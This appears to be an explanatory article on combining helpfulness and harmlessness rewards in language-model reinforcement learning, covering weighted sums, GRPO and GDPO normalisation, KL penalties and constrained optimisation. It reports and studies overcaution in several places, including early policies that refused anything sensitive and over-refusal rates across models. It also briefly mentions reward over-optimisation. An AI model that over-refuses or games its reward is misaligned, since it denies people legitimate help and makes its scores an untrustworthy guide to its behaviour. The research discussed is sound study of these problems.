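# Conjunctive and Weighted Rewards for Balancing Helpfulness and Harmlessness in AI Training

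## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the reward signal

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and then to imitate example answers. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A major aim of this stage is to make the model helpful, so that its responses serve what users ask for or need, and harmless, so that they avoid content that could cause harm or that breaks a stated policy. The training algorithm takes only one number per response, so developers must choose a rule for combining the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and different rules favour different answers.

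### From a scored response to a changed model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to any prompt. In each training step, the developer samples responses from the policy for a batch of prompts, and a scoring system gives each response a reward. The algorithm compares that reward with a baseline to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, and the further the advantage is from zero, the more the probabilities change. The next batch uses the updated policy. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the update as a coefficient multiplied by the direction that makes a given response more likely, so anything a developer wants the model to learn about helpfulness or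 harmlessness has to be expressed through that coefficient.

In mathematics and programming the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. No such check exists for helpfulness in general, so developers often train a reward model. People, or another AI system, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each response a score such that the probability of the better one winning is

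σ(score of the better response − score of the worse response),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that the first response should win about 88% of the time. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a raw reward-model score has no natural zero, which becomes awkward once somebody wants to multiply two of them.

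The other common source of rewards is a judge, usually a general-purpose language model given written instructions, sometimes as a list of separate criteria (a rubric). In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge decide whether each response was unsafe and whether it refused a prompt that was not unsafe. Judges can also grade responses on a scale, and the prompts in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) include a five-step scale of refusal. Step 1 is a direct answer, step 2 includes a response that declines the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative, and step 5 is a response that refuses even safe, related requests or scolds the user. During training on harmless prompts, that project averaged a refusal judge's verdict with a reward model's score, which is a simple case of combining two aims into one number.

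A policy that chases a reward model's score for long enough can drift into text that scores well and that people dislike. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference copy of the model, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. A response that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start therefore receives a penalty of about 2.3β. The choice of β varies a good deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of how Anthropic trained its assistants, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001 and suspected that they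 could have done without the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04, and *AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty to leave the model freer to explore.

The baseline remains. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of each response is

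(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.55, the mean is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is 0.096, dividing by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are −1.17, +0.39, +1.43 and −0.65. The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the second and third responses and lowers it for every token in the first and fourth. A clipping rule limits how much the algorithm can gain from moving any one token's probability too far at once. Dividing by three instead of four for the standard deviation would shrink the largest advantage from 1.43 to 1.24, and *OR Else* (2026) therefore lists that convention among the things the estimate depends on.

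The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so a response gets credit only for scoring above the group's average. A reward of 0.65 makes a response more likely here, but would make it less likely in a group that averaged 0.70. If all four responses earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt about which response to prefer. Larger groups make that less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question.

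### Why the two goals pull apart

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. Somebody ranking the pair for helpfulness alone should prefer the complete answer, and somebody ranking it for harmlessness should prefer the refusal. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank the two qualities separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

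Bai and colleagues had written a year earlier that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". They had crowdworkers ask for ordinary help in some conversations and pick the more helpful of two responses. In others, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance (50%) on the other. The helpfulness-only model therefore usually preferred the more harmful response to harmful requests.

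Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger models did better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the same data to study 54 small reward models built on the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. On one benchmark, the models trained only for harmlessness chose correctly in about 99% of comparisons where the right response was a refusal, but in about 6% of those where it was an answer. Models trained on both goals often did worse than specialists trained on only one. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, they got right an average of only 57% for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. These averages are weaker evidence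 than they look, because a model guessing between two responses would get 50% of those items right. The gap between 99% and 6% is harder to dismiss. But given what Bai and colleagues found about model size, we can't infer much from any of these results about interference in a large reward model.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness carried over from the reward models to the policies trained on them. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They attributed this to harmlessness being the easier goal. A policy can score well on a hostile prompt by recognising it and saying something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes skill across every subject that users raise. The policies had therefore over-optimised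 for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The data made this worse, because workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn. From these comparisons the model learned what to avoid, but very little about how to reply thoughtfully to a bad request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

Researchers now call this failure over-refusal, meaning that a model refuses a request it could have answered safely. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for what it called "exaggerated safety", contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts tend to look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Developers consider such refusals a drawback. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave,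 the company writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

Measurements suggest that a model can be safe without over-refusing. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They recorded how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in reply to toxic ones. Across the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had the reverse profile, at 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

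*SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. Its Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign borderline questions. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement with Al Hasan and Biswas. They counted any response without harmful content as safe, including a careful answer, while the *SSP-Bench* analysis describes its safer models as the ones that refuse more harmful prompts. Their sample also included models like Airavata that fail in both directions, which makes any trade-off among the better models harder to detect. Both results compare finished models from different developers, so neither shows what happens to a single model when its reward puts more weight on safety.

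Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably commonly refuse more harmless ones too, but a better model can avoid some of this trade-off. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that, on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

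### One request, four answers

The hard cases lie between the serial killer and the Python process. Zhang and colleagues point to dual-use prompts, whose intent is unclear and whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and to long, helpful responses that contain one short risky passage. Imagine a user who asks how to get into a phone without knowing the passcode. The user may have forgotten their own code, or may be holding somebody else's phone. The policy samples four answers:

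- full instructions for defeating the lock on any phone;
- a detailed guide to recovering one's own phone, with one passage that would also help a thief;
- a safe overview of the recovery routes open to an owner, and of the proof of ownership they require;
- a hard refusal.

The table shows invented helpfulness and safety scores from 0 to 1 for each answer, followed by the answer's reward under four rules. The all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if helpfulness is at least 0.5 and safety is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

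| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, one risky passage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |

With equal weights, the safe overview ranks first and the full instructions rank last. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the full instructions tie for first with the detailed answer, and the refusal ranks last. Multiplying the two scores puts the overview first, as equal weights do, but gives the full instructions zero reward because their safety score is zero. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the detailed answer, the full instructions and the refusal all receive zero.

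GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which it uses to update the policy. The equal-weight column is the group worked through earlier, with advantages of −1.17, +0.39, +1.43 and −0.65, so the answer with the risky passage becomes somewhat more likely. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give +0.78, +0.78, +0.12 and −1.67. The product gives −1.17, +0.52, +1.36 and −0.70, nearly the same as equal weights, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale between the two columns and little other difference remains in this group. The all-or-nothing rule gives +1.73 to the overview and −0.58 to each of the others.

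Two other rules are harder to fit in a column. Under a constraint, the policy would maximise helpfulness while keeping its average harm below a set limit, enforced by an adjustable penalty weight on harm (a Lagrange multiplier). A gate would give an answer its helpfulness score only if its safety score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the four answers would receive rewards of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.1.

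## Weighted sums of rewards

The simplest way to get one number from a helpfulness score and a safety score is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. If the two weights add up to 1, the rule is

reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety.

Rubrics work the same way with more terms. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divides by the total weight to keep the reward between 0 and 1. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), such linear rules are by far the most popular in the wider study of sequential decisions with several objectives.

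### A weight as an exchange rate

The ratio between the weights determines how much of one quality makes up for a loss of the other. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.4 in safety. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, call this ratio a tradeoff point. They give the example of a personal assistant choosing between flights that cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. If an hour counts nine times as much as a dollar, the one-hour flight scores best, and if the weights are reversed, the nine-hour flight does. At these prices, the nine-hour flight is best while an hour is worth less than $0.25, the five-hour flight from there to about $1.33, the two-hour flight up to $3, and the one-hour flight beyond that.

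The top-ranked answer about the locked phone also changes at certain values of w. The hard refusal ranks first when w is below about 0.17, the safe overview from there to 0.625, the detailed guide with one risky passage from 0.625 to 0.8, and the full instructions above 0.8. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore leave the top answer unchanged, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.65 would put the detailed guide first, which also helps thieves.

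The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Doubling the spread of the helpfulness scores has the same effect as doubling their weight. Two reward models trained on different data can easily differ that much in spread, so equal weights on their raw outputs may give the two scores very unequal influence.

### Answers that no weighting selects

Some answers never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, scored on helpfulness and then harmlessness: a fully helpful but harmful answer at (1, 0), a refusal at (0, 1), and a cautious partial answer at (0.45, 0.45). With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the other two answers always beats the partial answer. Multiplying the two scores instead ranks the partial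 answer first, with 0.2025 against zero for the other two.

A graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it is about to lose contact with the last answer. The segment joining the extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the partial answer lies below it, and the sliding line always leaves the partial answer before it leaves the last extreme. A slightly better partial answer at (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the segment and have the highest sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

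The partial answer at (0.45, 0.45) is on the Pareto front of these three answers, since neither extreme matches it on both scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the front from the convex hull, which contains only the options that some weighted sum would select. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that a learning algorithm using linear weighting found only the extreme solutions in small discrete test environments where the front had dents.

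### What changes when the policy randomises

A language model samples its answers, whereas the argument so far assumes that the policy gives one fixed answer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that when policies can randomise, the average outcomes they can reach form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every point on its Pareto front is then optimal for some set of positive weights, which is not guaranteed when policies cannot randomise.

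In the example, a policy that gives the harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both scores. This beats the partial answer, which scores 0.45 on both, so the partial answer is no longer on the front. Judged by averages, nothing is lost if the weighted sum never ranks the partial answer highest. But each user receives only one answer, so half would get the harmful answer, half would get a refusal, and nobody would get a response that was even moderately helpful and safe at once.

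Such mixtures are a general feature of weighted sums. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows, for the problems it covers, that a weighted sum has an optimum at a corner of the front and that every other point on the front is a mixture of corners. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that the convex hull is enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy when policies can randomise.

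Weights also give poor control over which mixture of actions the policy ends up with. Qiu and colleagues use an example with two actions, one scoring (0.2, 0.8) and the other (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two actions scores 0.5. With any other weights, one action alone scores highest. A developer who wanted a 70–30 mixture could not get it by choosing weights.

They recommend a rule called Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each objective falls short of its best attainable value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest result. Different weights select different mixtures. With equal weights, the rule would choose the partial answer from the three fixed answers, because its largest shortfall before weighting is 0.55, compared with 1 for each extreme. If the rule were applied to a policy's average scores, however, it would choose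 the half-and-half mixture, whose shortfalls are both 0.5. To prefer the partial answer to the mixture, a developer has to combine each response's scores non-linearly before averaging over responses. For example, the average product of the scores is 0.2025 for the partial answer and zero for the mixture.

How well the convexity result applies to language models is debatable. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a model's average scores depend on its parameters so non-linearly that no fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs. The proof by Qiu and colleagues does assume that a policy can take any probabilities. A neural network of fixed size can't, so the outcomes it can reach might form a non-convex front. But non-linearity alone doesn't make the front non-convex, and the main evidence from Lu and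 colleagues is indirect. They got better results by changing the weights during training, which could have other causes.

### The weights under a KL penalty

The KL penalty stops the policy from moving all its probability to the top-scoring answer. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL term has a known form:

probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

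where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor for each goal, exp(w × helpfulness ÷ β) and exp((1 − w) × safety ÷ β). An answer with a safety score of zero gets no boost from the safety factor, but it keeps the whole of its helpfulness factor, and that can be enough to make it common.

The table applies the formula to the three answers, for two different starting policies.

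| Starting policy: harmful, refusal, partial | Weights: helpfulness, safety | β | Final policy: harmful, refusal, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 38%, 38%, 23% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 50%, 50%, 0.3% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1 | 74%, 10%, 16% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.01 | almost 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 8%, 8%, 85% |
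| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 47%, 47%, 6% |

A policy that starts out giving the partial answer will mostly keep giving it under a strong penalty, even though both extremes earn higher rewards, but will almost abandon it under a weak one. The penalty also settles ties, which are a problem for the plain weighted sum, by keeping the probabilities of equally rewarded answers in their starting ratio. When the rewards differ, a weak penalty makes the result very sensitive to the weights. With β at 0.01, a shift in weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves almost all the probability to the harmful answer.

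The weights appear in the formula only divided by β, so doubling both weights is the same as halving β. The ratio between the weights sets how much of one reward is traded for the other, and their overall size sets how far the policy can move from the reference. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Choosing the weights

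A developer can train with several settings and compare the results, as Dai and colleagues did with seven fixed weights, but each setting costs a training run. OpenAI tried fitting the weights before training instead. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and a written policy on how to respond to unsafe requests. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for instance that it contains a short apology, that it judges the user, or that it complies. A language model acting as a grader estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities, together with a few broader classes such as "ideal", became the features in

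total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

There were 18 features for requests the model should answer, 20 for requests it should refuse outright, and 23 for requests that called for a gentler refusal, such as those about self-harm.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues took about 6,700 prompts and generated four responses to each, whose proper order followed from the policy. For a request that deserved a refusal, the set might contain a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair in which one response ranked above the other, the fitting procedure charged a loss of

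max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response).

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, and otherwise grows with the error. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were so few of them, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The procedure deals with the problem of scale by fitting the weights to the reward model they will be used with, so nobody has to guess how many points of helpfulness to deduct for a judgemental tone. Developers can also check the combined score on held-out examples before any reinforcement learning. On requests that deserved a refusal, Mu and colleagues found that the helpfulness model alone did not separate perfect refusals from forbidden content, while the combined score ranked them correctly. However, the check covers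 only the kinds of response in the sample. As in any weighted sum, a new response could still have a helpfulness score high enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule.

In human evaluations of models comparable in size to GPT-4, the policy trained with fitted rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided refusing safe prompts in 97.0%. A policy trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.6% and 98.1%, and one trained with human safety comparisons scored 100% and 84.7%. The evaluation had only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal, so the safety differences rest on few cases. The comparison with the human-data policy is also weak evidence about weighted sums, because the source of the feedback changed along with the reward. Mu and colleagues also had to repair the human dataset after an initial run, in which too few examples of bad refusals had produced a policy that refused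 every safe prompt in the test.

Their comparison of fitted and hand-set weights, on a smaller model, is more relevant. By hand, they assigned 1 to an ideal response, −1 to one with disallowed content, and a third or minus a third to those in between. The policy trained with these weights avoided unsafe content 96.2% of the time and over-refusal 90.3% of the time, against 94.5% and 93.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten gave 98.6% and 87.7%. (The appendix that lists these figures seems to have its two column headings swapped, so this reading follows the paper's text.) The larger weights made the policy somewhat safer but increased over-refusal, as expected if weights set an exchange rate between the two. Fitting therefore changed the balance without improving both. It clearly improved the style of refusals, which was ideal in 76.7% of cases with fitted weights,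 compared with 2.9% with the original hand-set weights and 67.5% after the tenfold increase.

In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Cai, Zhao and colleagues trained models that take both images and text and can ask the user a clarifying question. Their method, SAFE-PRO, gives 1.0 for a safe final answer and up to 0.2 for helpfulness, and deducts 0.3 for refusing a harmless request. An efficiency term with a weight of 0.05 deducts 0.025 for each clarifying question. They set these weights by hand and found one ratio that did not work.

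In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model "oscillated between over-refusal and unsafe compliance". Cai and colleagues report this in one sentence without figures, so it is better treated as an observation than a measured result. The weights may explain the oscillation. With equal weights, refusing a harmless request gets 1 for safety and a penalty of 1 for over-refusal, so it scores the same as an unsafe answer. With the final weights, leaving efficiency aside, a safe and fully helpful answer scores 1.2, a wrongful refusal 0.7 and an unsafe answer at most 0.2, which makes refusal a clear fallback in uncertain cases.

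The same project measured what the smaller terms contributed by removing them one at a time from the reward for a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without the over-refusal penalty, over-refusal on MOSSBench, a test of innocuous requests that look unsafe, rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. Unsafe completions also rose, from 15.8% to 18.0%, in dialogues where the simulated user had an unsafe aim. Removing the helpfulness term, which had a weight of only 0.2, hardly changed unsafe completions (16.2%) but reduced the share of dialogues that were safe and helpful with no unnecessary questions from 68% to 51%.

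### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO makes a weight harder to interpret because it sums the scores before subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. (With the standard deviation computed as in the earlier example, they are −1 and +1 in both cases.) When one response meets neither goal, the other therefore gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both.

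The alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. When two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, and the advantages remain −0.71 and +0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, the responses differ on both rewards, each reward contributes 0.71, and the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41. A final normalisation across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

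GRPO loses information both between groups and within them. Within a group, it still ranks a total of 2 above a total of 1, but it cannot distinguish two responses with the same total, such as one that is only helpful and one that is only safe. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who trained image-captioning models, prove the same for continuous scores in *BalCapRLa*. If the other responses are held fixed, a response's advantage depends only on the sum of its scores.

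Separate normalisation changes the effective weights of the rewards from prompt to prompt, because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation is the same as giving it a weight of one over that standard deviation. In the group of four answers about the locked phone, the standard deviation is 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.40 for safety, so nominally equal weights become about 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.47 for safety. Before the batch step, the advantages are −0.43 for the full instructions, +0.28 for the detailed guide, +0.66 for the safe overview and −0.52 for the refusal. The full instructions, which ranked last under ordinary GRPO with equal weights, now rank above the refusal only because the sampled answers happened to vary a little less in helpfulness than in safety.

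Separate normalisation also doesn't help in one situation that matters for safety. When every response in a group is either helpful or safe but not both, all the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With two equally weighted binary rewards, GDPO gives zero as well, because each response's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite and cancel. Liu and colleagues, however, present a group of this kind as one where GDPO keeps a signal.

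In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external software tools. One reward, worth 0 or 1, scored the output's format, and the other, from −3 to 3, scored whether the model called the right tools with the right arguments. They trained each model for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged the results of five runs. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and got the format right in 80.7% and 76.3% of cases, respectively. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and got the format right in 82.2% and 81.6% of cases.

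Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also gives totals of 0 and 2 a bigger gap than totals of 0 and 1. In the same experiment on the smaller model, this gave 29.3% accuracy, and no test case had the correct format. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so without rescaling it may have outweighed that easier signal.

A later comparison by He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found a less consistent benefit. They trained the same two sizes of model on the same kind of task and tested them on a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO scored higher on the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower on the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%). They attribute this to noise, because once the policy has almost mastered one goal, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly random, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates them. In their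 worked example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become normalised values of 1.41, large enough to reverse the order of two responses.

### When one goal is easier than the other

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights have the effect developers expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. In a smaller model trained the same way, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

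They then held the correctness weight at 1 and cut the length weight. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that lowering a weight changes which reward the model prioritises only if the weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

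GRPO's normalisation can reduce a weight's effect for another reason. If only one reward varies within a group, its weight multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. For example, when all the sampled responses to a harmless prompt are safe, a helpfulness weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.8. The ratio between the weights matters only in groups where both scores vary.

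Changing the form of the reward had a bigger effect than changing the weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses with correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. The table compares the two versions on AIME. Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME, and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit.

| Training method | Length reward | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
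|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with the unconditional reward made the model more concise but less accurate. With the conditional reward and GDPO, accuracy ended above its starting point, but more answers were overlong. The gains were smaller on easier tests. On the MATH benchmark, GDPO scored 93.9% with either reward, and on problems from another competition, AMC, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.9%. The AIME figures average 16 attempts at each problem, but the test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points amounts to between one and two problems. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 did steadily increase the share of overlong answers, so adjusting the weight gave finer control.

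A further experiment, on programming, used separate rewards for passing tests, brevity and running without errors. GDPO matched GRPO's pass rates and produced fewer overlong or faulty programs. All of these tasks involve mathematics, code or tool use. None tests safety, where rewards usually depend on a judge's opinion rather than an exact check and it is less obvious which goal is easier. Bai and colleagues' early policies learned to refuse more easily than to help, which suggests that harmlessness can be the easier goal, as length is here. If so, a modest cut in the safety weight might do little to reduce over-refusal. Other researchers have tried gates and log-sigmoid sums on safety tasks.

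### Weights that change during training

If goals differ in difficulty, the right weights at the start of training may be wrong by the end. He and colleagues adjust them at every step according to how much each reward still varies. They calculate each reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and set its weight to its share of the sum of these coefficients. A goal that the policy has nearly mastered has a high mean and little spread, so its weight shrinks. The gains in tool-calling accuracy were small. Adding the method to GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 36.27% to 36.35%. Adding it to GDPO raised them from 33.8% to 34.0% and from 35.6% to 36.6%. A developer can multiply these automatic weights by fixed ones to keep a stated priority. This would matter for safety, because the weight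 on harmlessness would otherwise fall when a policy had almost stopped giving harmful answers.

Lan and colleagues avoid the sum by training on one group of criteria at a time. They sorted the criteria of HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics, into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and rewarded only one of these in each stage. On 1,000 held-out questions, averaged over five random seeds, this raised the score from 0.690 to 0.716 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

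They attribute the gain to lower variance. Averaging several imperfectly correlated scores makes the total vary less between responses, and they measured a variance of 0.10 for the weighted sum against 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any overall reduction in spread, so lower variance cannot be the whole explanation. The order of the stages also affected the results. Alternating between helpfulness and harmlessness would be riskier than alternating between qualities of a medical answer, because a stage that rewarded only helpfulness would reward harmful compliance.

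Lu and colleagues' method raises the weight of a reward when its gradient, the direction in which it would push the model's parameters, is large and points the same way as those of the other rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, the adaptive weights gave an accuracy of 0.836 with answers averaging 650 tokens, while three sets of fixed weights gave 0.830 to 0.836 with averages of 831 to 861 tokens. The weight on brevity, the easiest goal, soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

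That appears to shorten answers by over a fifth without reducing accuracy. However, in another experiment in the same paper, which used a different learning-rate schedule and other changes to the training set-up, fixed weights that favoured brevity and clarity reached an accuracy of 0.837, also with 650 tokens. The advantage over fixed weights may therefore depend on how well the developer has tuned the rest of the training. Lu and colleagues also report a limit that bears directly on helpfulness and harmlessness. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and adjusting the weights brought little gain where the goals conflicted in this way.

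## Constrained optimisation and Lagrange multipliers

A developer who uses a weighted sum picks an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, and finds out after training how much harm the policy still does. Constrained optimisation reverses this. The developer picks how much harm to tolerate, and the training algorithm looks for the exchange rate. The problem is to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d,

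where the reward measures helpfulness, the cost measures harm and d is the limit. Both averages run over the prompts and the policy's own responses. Versions for language models usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does.

The idea comes from control problems. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The constrained version, which researchers usually credit to Eitan Altman's work of the late 1990s, adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Work on "safe reinforcement learning" has mostly tested it on simulated robots. In Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, and touching a hazard adds to its cost, which might have a limit of 50 per episode. A language model is a simpler case because the prompt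 can be the only state and the whole response the only action.

### From a limit to a weight

The usual method combines the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − d).

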